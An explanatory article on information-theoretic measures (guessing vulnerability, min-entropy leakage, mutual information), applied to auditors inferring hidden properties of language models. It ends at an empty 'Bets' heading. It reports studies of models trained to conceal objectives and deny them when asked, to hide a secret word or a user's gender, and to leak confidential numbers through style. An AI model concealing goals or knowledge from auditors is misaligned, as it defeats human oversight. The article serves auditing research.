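# Min-entropy leakage, guessing vulnerability and mutual information as measures of what a model's outputs reveal

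## What does it mean for a model's outputs to reveal a hidden property?

Min-entropy leakage and mutual information both measure how much an observer learns about something hidden from something visible. Mutual information goes back to Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s. Min-entropy leakage was developed later in computer security to measure how much a program's public output reveals about its secret input. The same question arises for large language models, which may have properties that nobody can read off directly, such as an objective the model conceals or a confidential number in its instructions. An observer who questions the model sees only its replies. Min-entropy leakage measures how much those replies improve the observer's chance of naming the property in a single guess, while mutual information measures how much they reduce the observer's uncertainty on average.

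### Properties a model does not state

Researchers usually plant the hidden property themselves so that they can score an observer's guesses against a known answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through sample conversations that display it and through invented documents that describe it. The resulting models often admitted to the behaviour when asked directly. A model that was good at hiding its aims would not do that, so the researchers trained them further not to confess, again by two methods, which made 56 models in all. A language model acting as an investigator then questions each one and ends with ten guesses about its behaviour.

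A hidden property can also be a piece of knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. They trained another to answer personal questions as if the user were a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The second model's advice depends on the gender it denies knowing, though each piece of advice looks harmless by itself.

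The simplest case is a confidential value in the model's context, the text available to it when it replies, which may include someone's calendar, passwords or health records. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a secret number, then asked for it directly 160 times and never got it. They also sent the models ordinary requests unrelated to the number and trained decoders to predict its digits from the replies, which worked for most of the models. A reply's length, formatting and word choice can all vary with the secret, and a reviewer who searches the text for the number or a paraphrase of it will find nothing. Fairoze and colleagues propose a mechanism they call suppression, in which a model told to guard a value tends to avoid it everywhere, and a decoder can use its absence to predict it.

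Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is an odder example. A researcher prompts one model to be obsessed with cats and has it continue sequences of numbers. Another model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes picks up the obsession. The title of a later paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), attributes this to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, so the effect may not be general. But when a trait does transfer, the numbers must have depended on it in some way.

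A model's outputs reveal something about a property if some outputs are more likely when the property takes one value than when it takes another. This is the usual, statistical definition, and it does not require a reader to spot the secret in the text. In computer security, the opposite condition is called noninterference, which means that the output is independent of the secret. Smith points out in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that designers often cannot achieve this. An election has to publish a tally, which depends on the individual votes. A login program that rejects a wrong password reveals that the password is not the one entered. Language models are in the same position, since an assistant whose replies never varied with its context would be useless. We therefore need to measure how much their outputs reveal.

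### Two senses of "probing"

Researchers use the word "probing" for two activities. One is questioning a model from outside and reading its replies. The other is examining the model's internal representations, also called activations, which are the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this second activity, in which a researcher trains a classifier, called a trained probe, to predict some property from the activations. In the broad sense, a probe is any test whose result an observer uses to infer a hidden property, whether the test reads text or activations.

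Auditors call access from outside a model black-box and access to its internals white-box, but they don't all separate the two in the same way. Cywiński and colleagues count as black-box any method that feeds a model tokens (the fragments of words it works with) and samples the next ones, so an auditor can write the first words of the model's reply and have the model continue. Fairoze and colleagues give their observer only the finished text that a paying customer would see, without the probabilities behind it, so their results are a lower bound on what someone with inside access could extract.

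The two kinds of access can suggest opposite conclusions. When Cywiński and colleagues asked the gender model directly, it wrote that it had no information about the user's gender, but its activations during the refusal carried strong signals for "female" (in examples the team picked for clarity). Outside questioning is still the usual case. In 2025, when Cywiński and colleagues wrote, external auditors generally had no other access to models before release. The same mathematics applies whether the observation is text or activations.

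### The channel

Quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security to which Smith's paper belongs, describes these situations with two variables and a table. The hidden property, X, is what the observer wants to learn. It may have two values, such as "present" and "absent", or a hundred, as for a two-digit secret. The observation, Y, is what the observer sees. The table, called the channel, has a row for each value of X and a column for each possible observation. The entry in row x and column y is the probability of observing y when X = x, so each row adds up to 1. If every entry is 0 or 1, the property determines the observation and the channel is deterministic. Language models normally generate words with some randomness, so their channels are probabilistic.

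A channel leaves out what the observer believed beforehand. That is the job of the prior, which gives each value of X a probability before anyone has looked. Multiplying each row of the channel by the prior probability of its value produces the joint distribution: the probability that a given property and a given observation occur together. The sum of a column in the joint table is the overall probability of that observation. Dividing the column by its sum gives the posterior, the probabilities of the values of X for an observer who has seen y. With π for the prior and C for the channel:

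- joint: P(x, y) = π(x) × C(x, y)
- observation: P(y) = the sum of P(x, y) over all values x
- posterior: P(x | y) = π(x) × C(x, y) / P(y)

The last line is Bayes' rule.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, give an example with three secrets, four outputs and a uniform prior. Two of the outputs differ in how often they occur, but an observer learns the same thing about the secret from either one because both lead to the same posterior. That posterior rules out one secret and assigns probabilities of three fifths and two fifths to the others.

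A language model has far more possible replies than anyone could tabulate, so an auditor has to sort them into a few bins. The sorting acts as a second channel placed after the model's own. Multiplying the two channels' tables as matrices gives a single table from property to bin, an operation that *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) calls cascade. If all the replies in a bin lead to the same posterior, the sorting loses no information. Otherwise it loses some. It can never add any, by a theorem that Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013) sum up in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* as "post-processing can only destroy information".

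Unlike a passive eavesdropper, an auditor also chooses the questions. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) models this with interactive channels, where both sides supply an input. The observer's input is a strategy that specifies the first question and the next question after every possible reply. Once the observer fixes a strategy, the result is an ordinary channel whose observation is the transcript. A model's channel therefore depends on the strategy. If a model has been thoroughly trained to deny the secret, asking for it directly may produce nearly identical rows, so the observer learns almost nothing, while asking the same model an indirect question may produce rows that differ a good deal.

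The framework assumes an observer who knows the channel and the prior and can do any amount of computation with them. Most auditors have less than this. Fairoze and colleagues show how to estimate the channel by writing contexts around chosen secrets, collecting the replies, and estimating how likely each kind of reply is under each secret. Auditors can use planted behaviours in the same way, provided that these resemble the behaviours they are worried about. The prior is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many deployed models conceal an objective. A posterior is what a perfect reasoner would conclude, and real auditors fall short of that. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools surfaced accurate evidence of a hidden behaviour, but their investigator agent failed to use it.

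### Bits

Both measures give their results in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when the two answers are equally likely. Five such questions are enough to find the right one of 32 equally likely possibilities, because each answer halves the number left and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. The base-2 logarithm, log₂, gives the number of bits, so log₂ 32 = 5. The result need not be a whole number. A random decimal digit holds log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so four random digits hold about 13.3 bits.

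Smith's simplest example is a program whose secret is a random 32-bit number and whose output is a copy of the last five bits. The output takes one of 32 values, each compatible with 2²⁷ secrets, about 134 million. Seeing the output therefore divides the number of candidates by 32. Logarithms turn that division into subtraction, so log₂ 32 = 5 bits have leaked and 27 remain. An output that rules out no candidates leaks log₂ 1 = 0 bits. When some secrets are more likely than others, counting candidates is no longer enough, and the two measures replace the count with different quantities.

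### A test for a hidden behaviour

Suppose that one model in ten has a certain hidden behaviour. An auditor has a test, perhaps a fixed list of questions with a rule for scoring the replies, that ends in either a flag or no flag. It flags 40% of the models that have the behaviour and 5% of those that do not. Those two rates determine the channel:

| Channel | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 0.40 | 0.60 |
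| Behaviour absent | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The prior is 0.1 for "present" and 0.9 for "absent". Multiplying the rows by these numbers gives the joint table:

| Joint distribution | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Behaviour absent | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.085 | 0.915 | 1 |

Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the behaviour, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model has the behaviour is 40/85, or about 47%. The same result follows more quickly from odds. A flag is eight times as likely from a model with the behaviour as from one without (0.40 against 0.05), so prior odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9. If the test doesn't flag a model, the probability falls from 10% to 60/915, or about 6.6%. The two posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, must average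 10%, because testing the models doesn't change how many of them have the behaviour.

If the auditor has one guess per model at whether the behaviour is "present" or "absent", the better guess before the test is "absent". When the test raises no flag, "absent" is even more likely to be correct. A flag makes the behaviour almost five times as probable, but "absent" is still the better guess, at 53% to 47%, so the test changes none of the auditor's answers.

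The same thing can happen in medical screening for rare diseases. In an example from XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone*, a test with 99% accuracy comes back positive for about 15 sick people and 29 healthy ones, so a person with a positive result is still more likely to be healthy. The auditor's case is close. If one model in eight had the behaviour, the odds that a flagged model had it would be 8 to 7, and "present" would be the better guess.

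Whether the auditor has learned anything from the test depends on the auditor's goal. If the goal is to choose which models to examine more closely, the auditor has learned a great deal, since the 85 flagged models include 40 of the 100 that have the behaviour. But if the auditor has to make one guess per model, the test doesn't help, because the best guesses are the same without it. This is why min-entropy leakage and mutual information give the test different scores.

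## What does guessing vulnerability measure?

Guessing vulnerability is the probability that an observer's best single guess of a hidden property is right. The word has nothing to do with security flaws here. The best guess is always the most probable value, so the vulnerability before any observation is the largest probability in the prior:

- prior vulnerability: V(X) = the maximum of P(x) over all values x

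If one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, the best guess about any given model is "absent" and V(X) is 0.9. If the property is a random two-digit number, all guesses are equally good and V(X) is 0.01.

Smith proposed measuring leakage with guessing vulnerability in 2009. Most researchers who studied leaky programs at the time used Shannon entropy and mutual information, then looked for theorems that would turn the results into limits on what an attacker could do. Smith found those theorems weak, and he gave a pair of programs that mutual information ranks in the wrong order for an attacker with one guess. He suggested choosing the guarantee first, in his case a limit on the probability that an attacker guesses the secret in one try, and then defining the measure in terms of that probability, so that the guarantee follows from the definition. The approach caught on, and Aarhus University's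 course slides *Quantitative security* (2025) describe min-entropy, the logarithmic form of vulnerability, as the consensus definition.

Guessing vulnerability depends only on the largest probability in the prior, and Smith himself called it "a rather crude measure". A property with two equally likely values has a vulnerability of 0.5, and so does a property with one value at probability 0.5 and a thousand unlikely values sharing the rest. A secret's length does not by itself affect its vulnerability. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) point out in *An axiomatization of information flow measures* that short passwords are weak because each one is fairly probable, and that putting a thousand zeros in front of every password would not necessarily help.

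### The best guess after an observation

An observer who has seen y should guess the value with the highest posterior probability, and that guess is right with probability max P(x | y). Some observations leave the observer better placed than others. Posterior vulnerability is the average over all of them, weighted by how often each one occurs:

- posterior vulnerability: V(X|Y) = the sum over y of P(y) × the maximum over x of P(x | y)

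There is a quicker way to calculate it. P(y) is the same for every x, so it can move inside the maximum, and by Bayes' rule P(y) × P(x | y) equals P(x) × P(y | x), which is an entry in the joint table. Therefore:

- V(X|Y) = the sum over y of the maximum over x of P(x) × P(y | x)

The observer's chance of guessing right after seeing the output is the sum of the largest entries in each column of the joint table. For the auditor's test at a 10% prior, the largest entries are 0.045 under "flag" and 0.855 under "no flag", which add up to 0.9. In the earlier example with three equally likely secrets and four outputs, the column maxima are 1/3, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12, so the observer's chance of a right guess rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

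*Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) derives the same formula from the probability of a wrong guess. A rule f that assigns a guess to each observation y is wrong with probability 1 minus the sum over y of P(y) × P(f(y) | y). This probability is smallest when f always picks the most probable value given y, and statisticians call the minimum the Bayes error or Bayes risk. Posterior vulnerability is therefore 1 minus the Bayes error. No classifier that works only from Y can have an average accuracy above V(X|Y), however much data or computation went into it.

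Posterior vulnerability is an average, so an observation that reveals the whole secret but rarely occurs raises it only slightly. Suppose a login program compares one attempt with a password drawn at random from a million. The program accepts once in a million times, and the observer then knows the password. Smith considers a measure based only on the worst output, but objects that it would rate this program as badly as one that prints the password every time. The average is more useful because it reflects the small change in the observer's chance of guessing the password, from one in a million to two in a million.

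### From probability to bits

Taking logarithms expresses these probabilities as bits of uncertainty:

- min-entropy: H∞(X) = log₂ (1 / V(X))
- conditional min-entropy: H∞(X|Y) = log₂ (1 / V(X|Y))
- min-entropy leakage: H∞(X) − H∞(X|Y) = log₂ (V(X|Y) / V(X))

Min-entropy and Shannon's entropy both belong to a family of entropies that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. For n equally likely values, they all equal log₂ n. For any other distribution, min-entropy is the smallest, hence the name. Cryptographers used the conditional version before Smith did. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making secret keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, defines an equivalent quantity called "average min-entropy".

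Each bit of leakage doubles the observer's chance of guessing correctly. The remaining min-entropy gives that chance, since V(X|Y) = 2 to the power of −H∞(X|Y). If 3 bits remain, an observer with one guess succeeds one time in eight.

For deterministic programs with equally likely secrets, Smith shows that the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. With n secrets, every non-zero entry in the joint table is 1/n, so the largest entry in each column is also 1/n. V(X|Y) is the sum of these largest entries, which is k/n when there are k possible outputs. Dividing by the prior vulnerability, 1/n, gives k, so the leakage is log₂ k.

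The program that copies the last five bits of a number has 32 outputs and leaks 5 bits, which agrees with the earlier count of candidates. The login program has two outputs, so it leaks 1 bit whether there are a thousand possible passwords or a billion. A program that reports whether the secret is above or below the midpoint of its range also leaks 1 bit, even though it always eliminates half the candidates and the login program usually eliminates only one. The two programs are equally useful to an observer who has to guess straight afterwards. The login program has a small chance of revealing the secret, while the midpoint program always slightly improves the odds of guessing it.

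### When the leakage is zero

At a 10% prior the auditor's test leaves vulnerability at 0.9, so its min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The result depends on the prior as well as on the test. Suppose that half the models have the behaviour. The joint table becomes:

| Joint distribution | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Behaviour absent | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.50 |

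The column maxima are now 0.20 and 0.475. The auditor guesses "present" after a flag and "absent" otherwise, and is right 67.5% of the time instead of 50%. The leakage is log₂ (0.675 / 0.5) = log₂ 1.35, or about 0.43 bits. The same test at four different priors gives:

| Share of models with the behaviour | Best guess after a flag | Best guess after no flag | V(X) | V(X\|Y) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
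| 10% | absent | absent | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 bits |
| 12.5% | present | absent | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.01 bits |
| 50% | present | absent | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.43 bits |
| 70% | present | present | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 bits |

The leakage is positive only when the share is between 1/9 and about 61%. Below that range, the best guess is "absent" even when there is a flag, and above it, the best guess is "present" even when there isn't one.

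The general condition is that min-entropy leakage is zero exactly when no observation changes the best guess. To see why, let x* be the best guess before the observation. Its row in the joint table adds up to V(X). Posterior vulnerability replaces each entry in that row with the largest entry in its column, which is at least as big. The total can therefore never fall, and it stays the same only if row x* already holds the largest entry in every column. (A tie for largest counts, since the observer can then keep the old guess at no cost.)

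Screening tests for rare diseases can score zero for the same reason. In their paper on additive and multiplicative leakage, Alvim and colleagues describe a cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and falsely flags 7% of healthy people. If one person in 125 has cancer, the test leaks 0 bits.

So a leakage of zero does not show that the outputs are independent of the property, unless all values of X are equally likely. In that case, each value is a best guess beforehand, so the argument above applies to every row. Each row must then hold the largest entry in every column, which is possible only if all the rows are identical, meaning that the outputs are independent of X. This is a good reason to build experiments with even priors, as in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), where one task is to pick which of two stories has a given secret word behind it.

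### Why the average comes before the logarithm

Rényi never defined a conditional version of his entropies, and according to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) there is no agreement on what it should be. The obvious candidate follows Shannon's method, which computes the entropy of each posterior and averages the results. Christian Cachin used this version in a 1997 thesis on cryptography. For min-entropy, it means taking the logarithm of the observer's chance of guessing correctly after each observation, then averaging. Smith averages the chances first and then takes the logarithm.

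The order matters because averaging the logarithms can make leakage negative. Alvim and colleagues give an example in their 2019 paper. A secret has two values with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so its min-entropy is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. A third of the time, the output reveals that the secret is the likelier value, which leaves 0 bits of min-entropy. The rest of the time, the two values are equally likely given the output, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.67 bits, so the calculated leakage is −0.08 bits. Smith's version gives a leakage of 0 because the observer's overall chance of guessing correctly is still 2/3. The observer is certain to be right a third of the time and has a 1/2 chance otherwise.

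The auditor's test at a 10% prior has the same problem. After a flag, the auditor is only 53% sure of "absent" (0.92 bits), and without one, 93% sure (0.10 bits). The weighted average is 0.168 bits, up from 0.152 before the test, so the leakage is about −0.016 bits. A loss of confidence adds more bits than an equal gain removes, so the averaged version is negative whenever observations change the observer's confidence but not the best guess.

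Negative leakage makes no sense for guessing, because an observer who knows the channel can always ignore the output and do as well as before. The 2019 paper turns this into a condition on the vulnerability measure. If someone picks one of two lists at random and draws a password from it, an attacker who knows which list was picked should do at least as well, on average, as one who does not. A vulnerability measure that meets this condition for all pairs of lists is convex. The probability of a right guess is convex, but its logarithm is not. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) shows that when posterior vulnerability is an average over observations, leakage is guaranteed not to be negative if and only if vulnerability is convex.

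Ngo and Huisman (2014), in *Quantitative Security Analysis for Programs with Low Input and Noisy Output*, disagree with Smith's choice and prefer to average the logarithms. Their main example is a password with three possible values, A1 at 98% and A2 and A3 at 1% each. An attacker may try one value on a password checker before making the final guess. Trying A1 usually confirms what the attacker already believed, and a rejection leaves A2 and A3 equally likely. Trying A2 occasionally reveals that the password is this unlikely value, and otherwise makes A1 slightly more certain. Ngo and Huisman think A2 is clearly the more informative try. Their measure ranks A2 higher, at 0.0147 bits against 0.0092 for A1, while Smith's gives 0.0147 for both.

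For an attacker with one guess, though, the equal scores are correct, because the attacker guesses right 99% of the time in either case. Ngo and Huisman's intuition is about how much the attacker's beliefs change, which is a different quantity, though also a reasonable one to measure.

They also defend negative leakage, arguing that an operator can protect the secret by adding noise to a program's output. In their proposal, the attacker does not know about the noise. Someone who trusts misleading outputs can guess worse than someone who never saw them, and so can an auditor who is wrong about how a model behaves. Min-entropy leakage does not cover this case because it is defined for an observer who knows the channel.

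### Several guesses

Most attackers can guess more than once (the investigator agent in *AuditBench* gets ten guesses), but vulnerability still limits their chance of success. No value of X has a probability above V(X), so m guesses succeed with probability at most m × V(X). The same argument applies to each posterior, so after an observation the limit is m × V(X|Y). Both limits hold even if the attacker guesses one at a time, provided that the only feedback between guesses is that the last one was wrong.

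If V(X|Y) is 0.02, ten guesses succeed at most 20% of the time. Conversely, an investigator who succeeds 60% of the time with ten guesses must have at least a 6% chance with one. Smith uses this limit to defend a measure based on one guess, arguing that if an attacker with a practical number of guesses is a serious threat, the vulnerability to one guess cannot be negligible.

How close the limit is to the true probability depends on the distribution. For a random two-digit number it is exact, since ten guesses succeed 10% of the time. For Ngo and Huisman's password it is useless, because two guesses succeed with probability 0.99 and the limit is 1.96, which is more than any probability can be.

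### Ratio or difference

Smith's min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio V(X|Y) / V(X). Braun and colleagues call the ratio itself multiplicative leakage. They also propose additive leakage, the difference V(X|Y) − V(X), which is how many percentage points the observation adds to the observer's chance of guessing correctly, or equivalently takes off the probability of error.

Min-entropy leakage and the absolute increase in guessing vulnerability can give very different impressions. A rise in vulnerability from one in a million to two in a million is 1 bit of leakage, and so is a rise from 0.5 to 1, but the absolute increases are 0.000001 and 0.5. The observer will still almost certainly guess wrong after the first rise, but will always guess right after the second.

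Braun and colleagues prove that, for a fixed prior, the ratio and the difference rank programs by leakage in the same order. Both start from the same V(X), so the order depends only on which program has the larger V(X|Y). An auditor choosing the better of two tests for the same set of models can use either measure.

The ratio and the difference can lead to different conclusions when the priors differ. One of Braun and colleagues' examples is a program that takes a k-bit number. If the number is 0 or 1, the program prints it, and otherwise it prints a random number from the remaining range. If all inputs are equally likely, the observer's chance of guessing the input rises from 1 in 2ᵏ to 3 in 2ᵏ. If the input is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the output always identifies it, so the chance rises from 1/3 to 1. The ratio is 3 in both cases, for a leakage of about 1.58 bits, but for large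 k the difference is almost nothing in the first case and 2/3 in the second.

Differences can mislead too. In the paper that describes the cancer test, Alvim and colleagues compare a rise in vulnerability from 0.000001 to 0.300001 with a rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Both are rises of 0.3, but they consider the first far more significant because it turns a hopeless attack into a promising one. They suggest as a rough rule that leakage is significant only if the ratio and the difference are both large. The difference is the natural choice when a right guess is worth money, because multiplying it by the value of a right guess gives the most an attacker should pay to see the output.

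A third option is to compare the probabilities of error. *Bayes Security* (2020) divides the error after the observation by the error before it, so that 1 means no leakage and 0 means that the observer never fails. This may look like Smith's ratio under another name, but it behaves quite differently, as a few cases show:

| Vulnerability before and after | Leakage | Difference | Error after ÷ error before |
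|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 to 0.000002 | 1 bit | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.675 (the auditor's test at an even prior) | 0.43 bits | 0.175 | 0.65 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 (Ngo and Huisman's password) | 0.015 bits | 0.01 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the observation halves the observer's mistakes, yet min-entropy leakage is close to zero. It must be small whenever the observer was nearly always right before the observation. If V(X) is 0.98, even an output that reveals everything leaks only log₂ (1 / 0.98), or about 0.03 bits. This is usual for rare behaviours in deployed models, where guessing "absent" is almost always right.

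A larger leakage also does not always mean that a secret is in more danger. In Smith's election example, each voter chooses between two candidates at random, and an observer who sees the tally tries to guess every individual vote. With one voter, the tally reveals the vote, so the observer's chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/2 to 1 and the leakage is 1 bit. With six voters, there are 64 possible sets of votes and seven possible tallies, so the leakage is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, but the observer's chance of success is only 7 in 64. A leakage figure is much easier to interpret when reported with the vulnerabilities before and after the observation, because the ratio, the difference and the error rates can all be calculated from those two numbers.

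## What does mutual information measure?

Mutual information is the average reduction in the Shannon entropy of a hidden property from seeing an observation. Guessing vulnerability depends only on the largest probability in a distribution, while Shannon entropy depends on all of them. Each value x has a surprisal, log₂ (1 / P(x)), which is the number of bits an observer gains on learning that x is the true value. A value with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a value with probability 1/1,024 has one of 10 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal:

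- Shannon entropy: H(X) = the sum over x of P(x) × log₂ (1 / P(x))

Entropy is zero when one value is certain. For n values, it reaches its maximum of log₂ n when all are equally likely, so two equally likely values have an entropy of 1 bit. If one value has probability 0.5 and a thousand others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 6 bits, although the vulnerability is 0.5 in both cases.

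Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that only the entropy formula, up to the choice of unit, meets three conditions. Small changes in the probabilities should change the uncertainty only slightly. Uncertainty should increase with the number of equally likely values. Splitting a choice into two steps should leave the total uncertainty the same, with the second step weighted by its probability. For example, choosing among values with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is equivalent to tossing a fair coin and then, half the time, choosing between two values with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy is 1.46 bits either way. Shannon did not rely on this theorem, because he thought the "real justification" for the definition lay in its implications.

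### From entropy to mutual information

Each observation leads to a posterior, which has an entropy of its own. Averaging these entropies gives the conditional entropy, and subtracting it from the original entropy gives the mutual information:

- conditional entropy: H(X|Y) = the sum over y of P(y) × the entropy of the posterior given y
- mutual information: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

In the auditor's test, one model in ten has the behaviour, so the entropy before the test is 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂ (1 / 0.9), or 0.469 bits. If the test raises no flag, the probability of the behaviour falls to 6.6% and the entropy to 0.349 bits. A flag raises the probability to 47%, which is close to an even chance, so the entropy rises to 0.998 bits. Flags occur 8.5% of the time, so the conditional entropy is 0.085 × 0.998 + 0.915 × 0.349 = 0.404 bits. The mutual information is 0.469 − 0.404 = 0.065 bits.

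The auditor is therefore more uncertain about a flagged model than about an untested one. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) warn in their textbook that observations reduce entropy on average but not in every case. Mutual information is never negative because the average entropy after an observation never exceeds the entropy before it.

Like min-entropy leakage, it depends on the prior:

| Share of models with the behaviour | Entropy before | Entropy after | Mutual information |
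|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.404 | 0.065 bits |
| 12.5% | 0.544 | 0.467 | 0.077 bits |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.859 | 0.14 bits |
| 70% | 0.881 | 0.772 | 0.11 bits |

It is positive in every row, including the first and last, where the test never changes the auditor's best guess.

### When mutual information is zero

Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. To see this, write it in terms of the joint distribution:

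- I(X;Y) = the sum over x and y of P(x, y) × log₂ (P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)))

If X and Y are independent, P(x, y) always equals P(x) × P(y), so every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and mutual information is 0. To prove the converse, let t be the inverted ratio, P(x) × P(y) / P(x, y). Its natural logarithm, ln t, is at most t − 1, with equality only when t = 1. The average of t under the joint distribution is at most 1, so the average of ln t is at most 0. Mutual information is the negative of that average, converted to bits, so it is at least 0. It equals 0 only if t = 1 for every pair that can occur and every pair with P(x) × P(y) above 0 can occur. Together, these conditions mean that X and Y are independent.

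A mutual information of zero is thus stronger evidence than a min-entropy leakage of zero, which may only mean that the best guess stayed the same. But the prior must give every value of X some probability. If the auditor has ruled out a hidden objective in advance, a zero is no evidence of how a model with that objective would behave.

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, so it also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X). In a deterministic program, the secret determines the output, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information is the entropy of the output. With a million equally likely passwords, the mutual information is 1 bit for the midpoint program and about 0.00002 bits for the login program, because the login program's answer is almost always "no".

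### Sending messages

Shannon wanted to know how fast a sender can transmit messages over a noisy channel. One of his examples is a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. He subtracted the conditional entropy, 81 bits a second, from the 1,000 sent, which gives a rate of 919 bits a second. This is lower than the 990 digits that arrive correctly each second because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If the line were completely random, half its digits would still match by chance, so counting correct digits would give a rate of 500 bits a second. The conditional entropy would be 1,000 bits a second, so Shannon's rate would be 0.

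A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information it has under any prior. Shannon proved that a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired, and that no code achieves this above capacity. The auditor's test has a capacity of about 0.142 bits, which it reaches when 44% of the models have the behaviour. A developer who trained thousands of models could encode a message in the choice of which ones have the behaviour, and someone who saw only the flags could recover about 142 bits per thousand models with almost no errors.

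This interpretation requires a long series of models and a sender who chooses X for each one, using a code the receiver knows. An auditor with one model has neither, and asking that model many questions doesn't replace the series, because X stays the same throughout. According to Polyanskiy and Wu, communication differs from statistics mainly in that an engineer designs the set of possible inputs, while a statistician has to accept whatever the problem supplies.

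Another of Shannon's theorems doesn't require a sender who chooses X. An assistant who can see both the test results and the truth would need about 469 bits to tell an auditor without the results exactly which of 1,000 models have the behaviour. If the auditor already has the results, about 404 bits are enough, so the test saves 65 bits. The theorem still requires many models, because the saving comes from encoding the answers together.

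### Yes-or-no questions

Entropy is often described as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a value. This is exactly right for Shannon's example of four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best strategy is to ask about the most likely letter, then the next most likely, and then which of the last two it is. This takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise. The average is 1.75 questions, and the entropy is 1.75 bits.

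The match is usually only approximate, because identifying any particular value takes a whole number of questions. With the best strategy, the average number of questions is at least H(X) and less than H(X) + 1. The same limits apply after an observation, with H(X|Y) in place of H(X), so the average number of questions saved can differ from the mutual information by almost one in either direction. These limits also assume that a question can divide the values in any way. A password checker is far more restrictive, since it only answers whether one particular guess is right.

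For a single model in the auditor's example, the test saves no questions. The auditor has to ask whether the model has the behaviour, and still has to ask after the test because neither result is conclusive.

Fractions of a bit matter when one question can cover several models. With two untested models, the auditor can first ask whether both lack the behaviour, and 81% of the time the answer is yes. The average is 1.29 questions for the pair, or 0.645 per model. With larger groups, the average per model approaches 0.469 questions without the test and 0.404 with it, a difference of about 65 questions per thousand models.

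### Forecasts

In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) object to mutual information as a measure of leakage, partly because its practical meanings come from transmitting and compressing data, which are different problems from guessing a secret. The objection is fair for the interpretations above, but mutual information also has a meaning for forecasts, which applies to a single model that nobody designed to send messages.

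Suppose a forecaster states a probability for each value of X. The logarithmic loss is log₂ (1 / q) bits, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the true value. The loss is 0 bits if q is 1, 1 bit if q is 1/2, and infinite if q is 0. The forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. Any other report has a higher expected loss, by the same inequality that proves mutual information is never negative.

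A perfect forecaster, who knows the prior and the channel, therefore has an expected loss of H(X) before the observation and H(X|Y) after it. The difference is the mutual information. For the auditor's test, the losses are:

| Model and result | Share of models | Loss without the test | Loss with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, flag | 4% | 3.32 | 1.09 |
| Present, no flag | 6% | 3.32 | 3.93 |
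| Absent, flag | 4.5% | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Absent, no flag | 85.5% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average | | 0.469 | 0.404 |

The test makes the forecast worse for the models it misses or wrongly flags, which are about one in ten. The largest gain comes from the 4% of models that have the behaviour and get a flag. Overall, the test improves the forecast slightly, reducing the forecaster's average loss by 0.065 bits, or 14%. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probability given to the truth rises from 72.2% to 75.6%.

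For one model, this is an expected saving, averaged over the forecaster's uncertainty about the model and over the possible results. It requires no repetition, but it does require accurate probabilities. An overconfident auditor who announces a 95% chance of the behaviour after every flag and 2% otherwise has an average loss of 0.56 bits, and would do better to ignore the test and say 10% every time. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, argue that measures based on reduced uncertainty are inadequate when an attacker's assumptions may be wrong, and propose measuring the accuracy of the attacker's beliefs instead. In practice, a trained classifier replaces the perfect forecaster, and its average logarithmic loss, the cross-entropy, is used to estimate H(X|Y).

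### Bets

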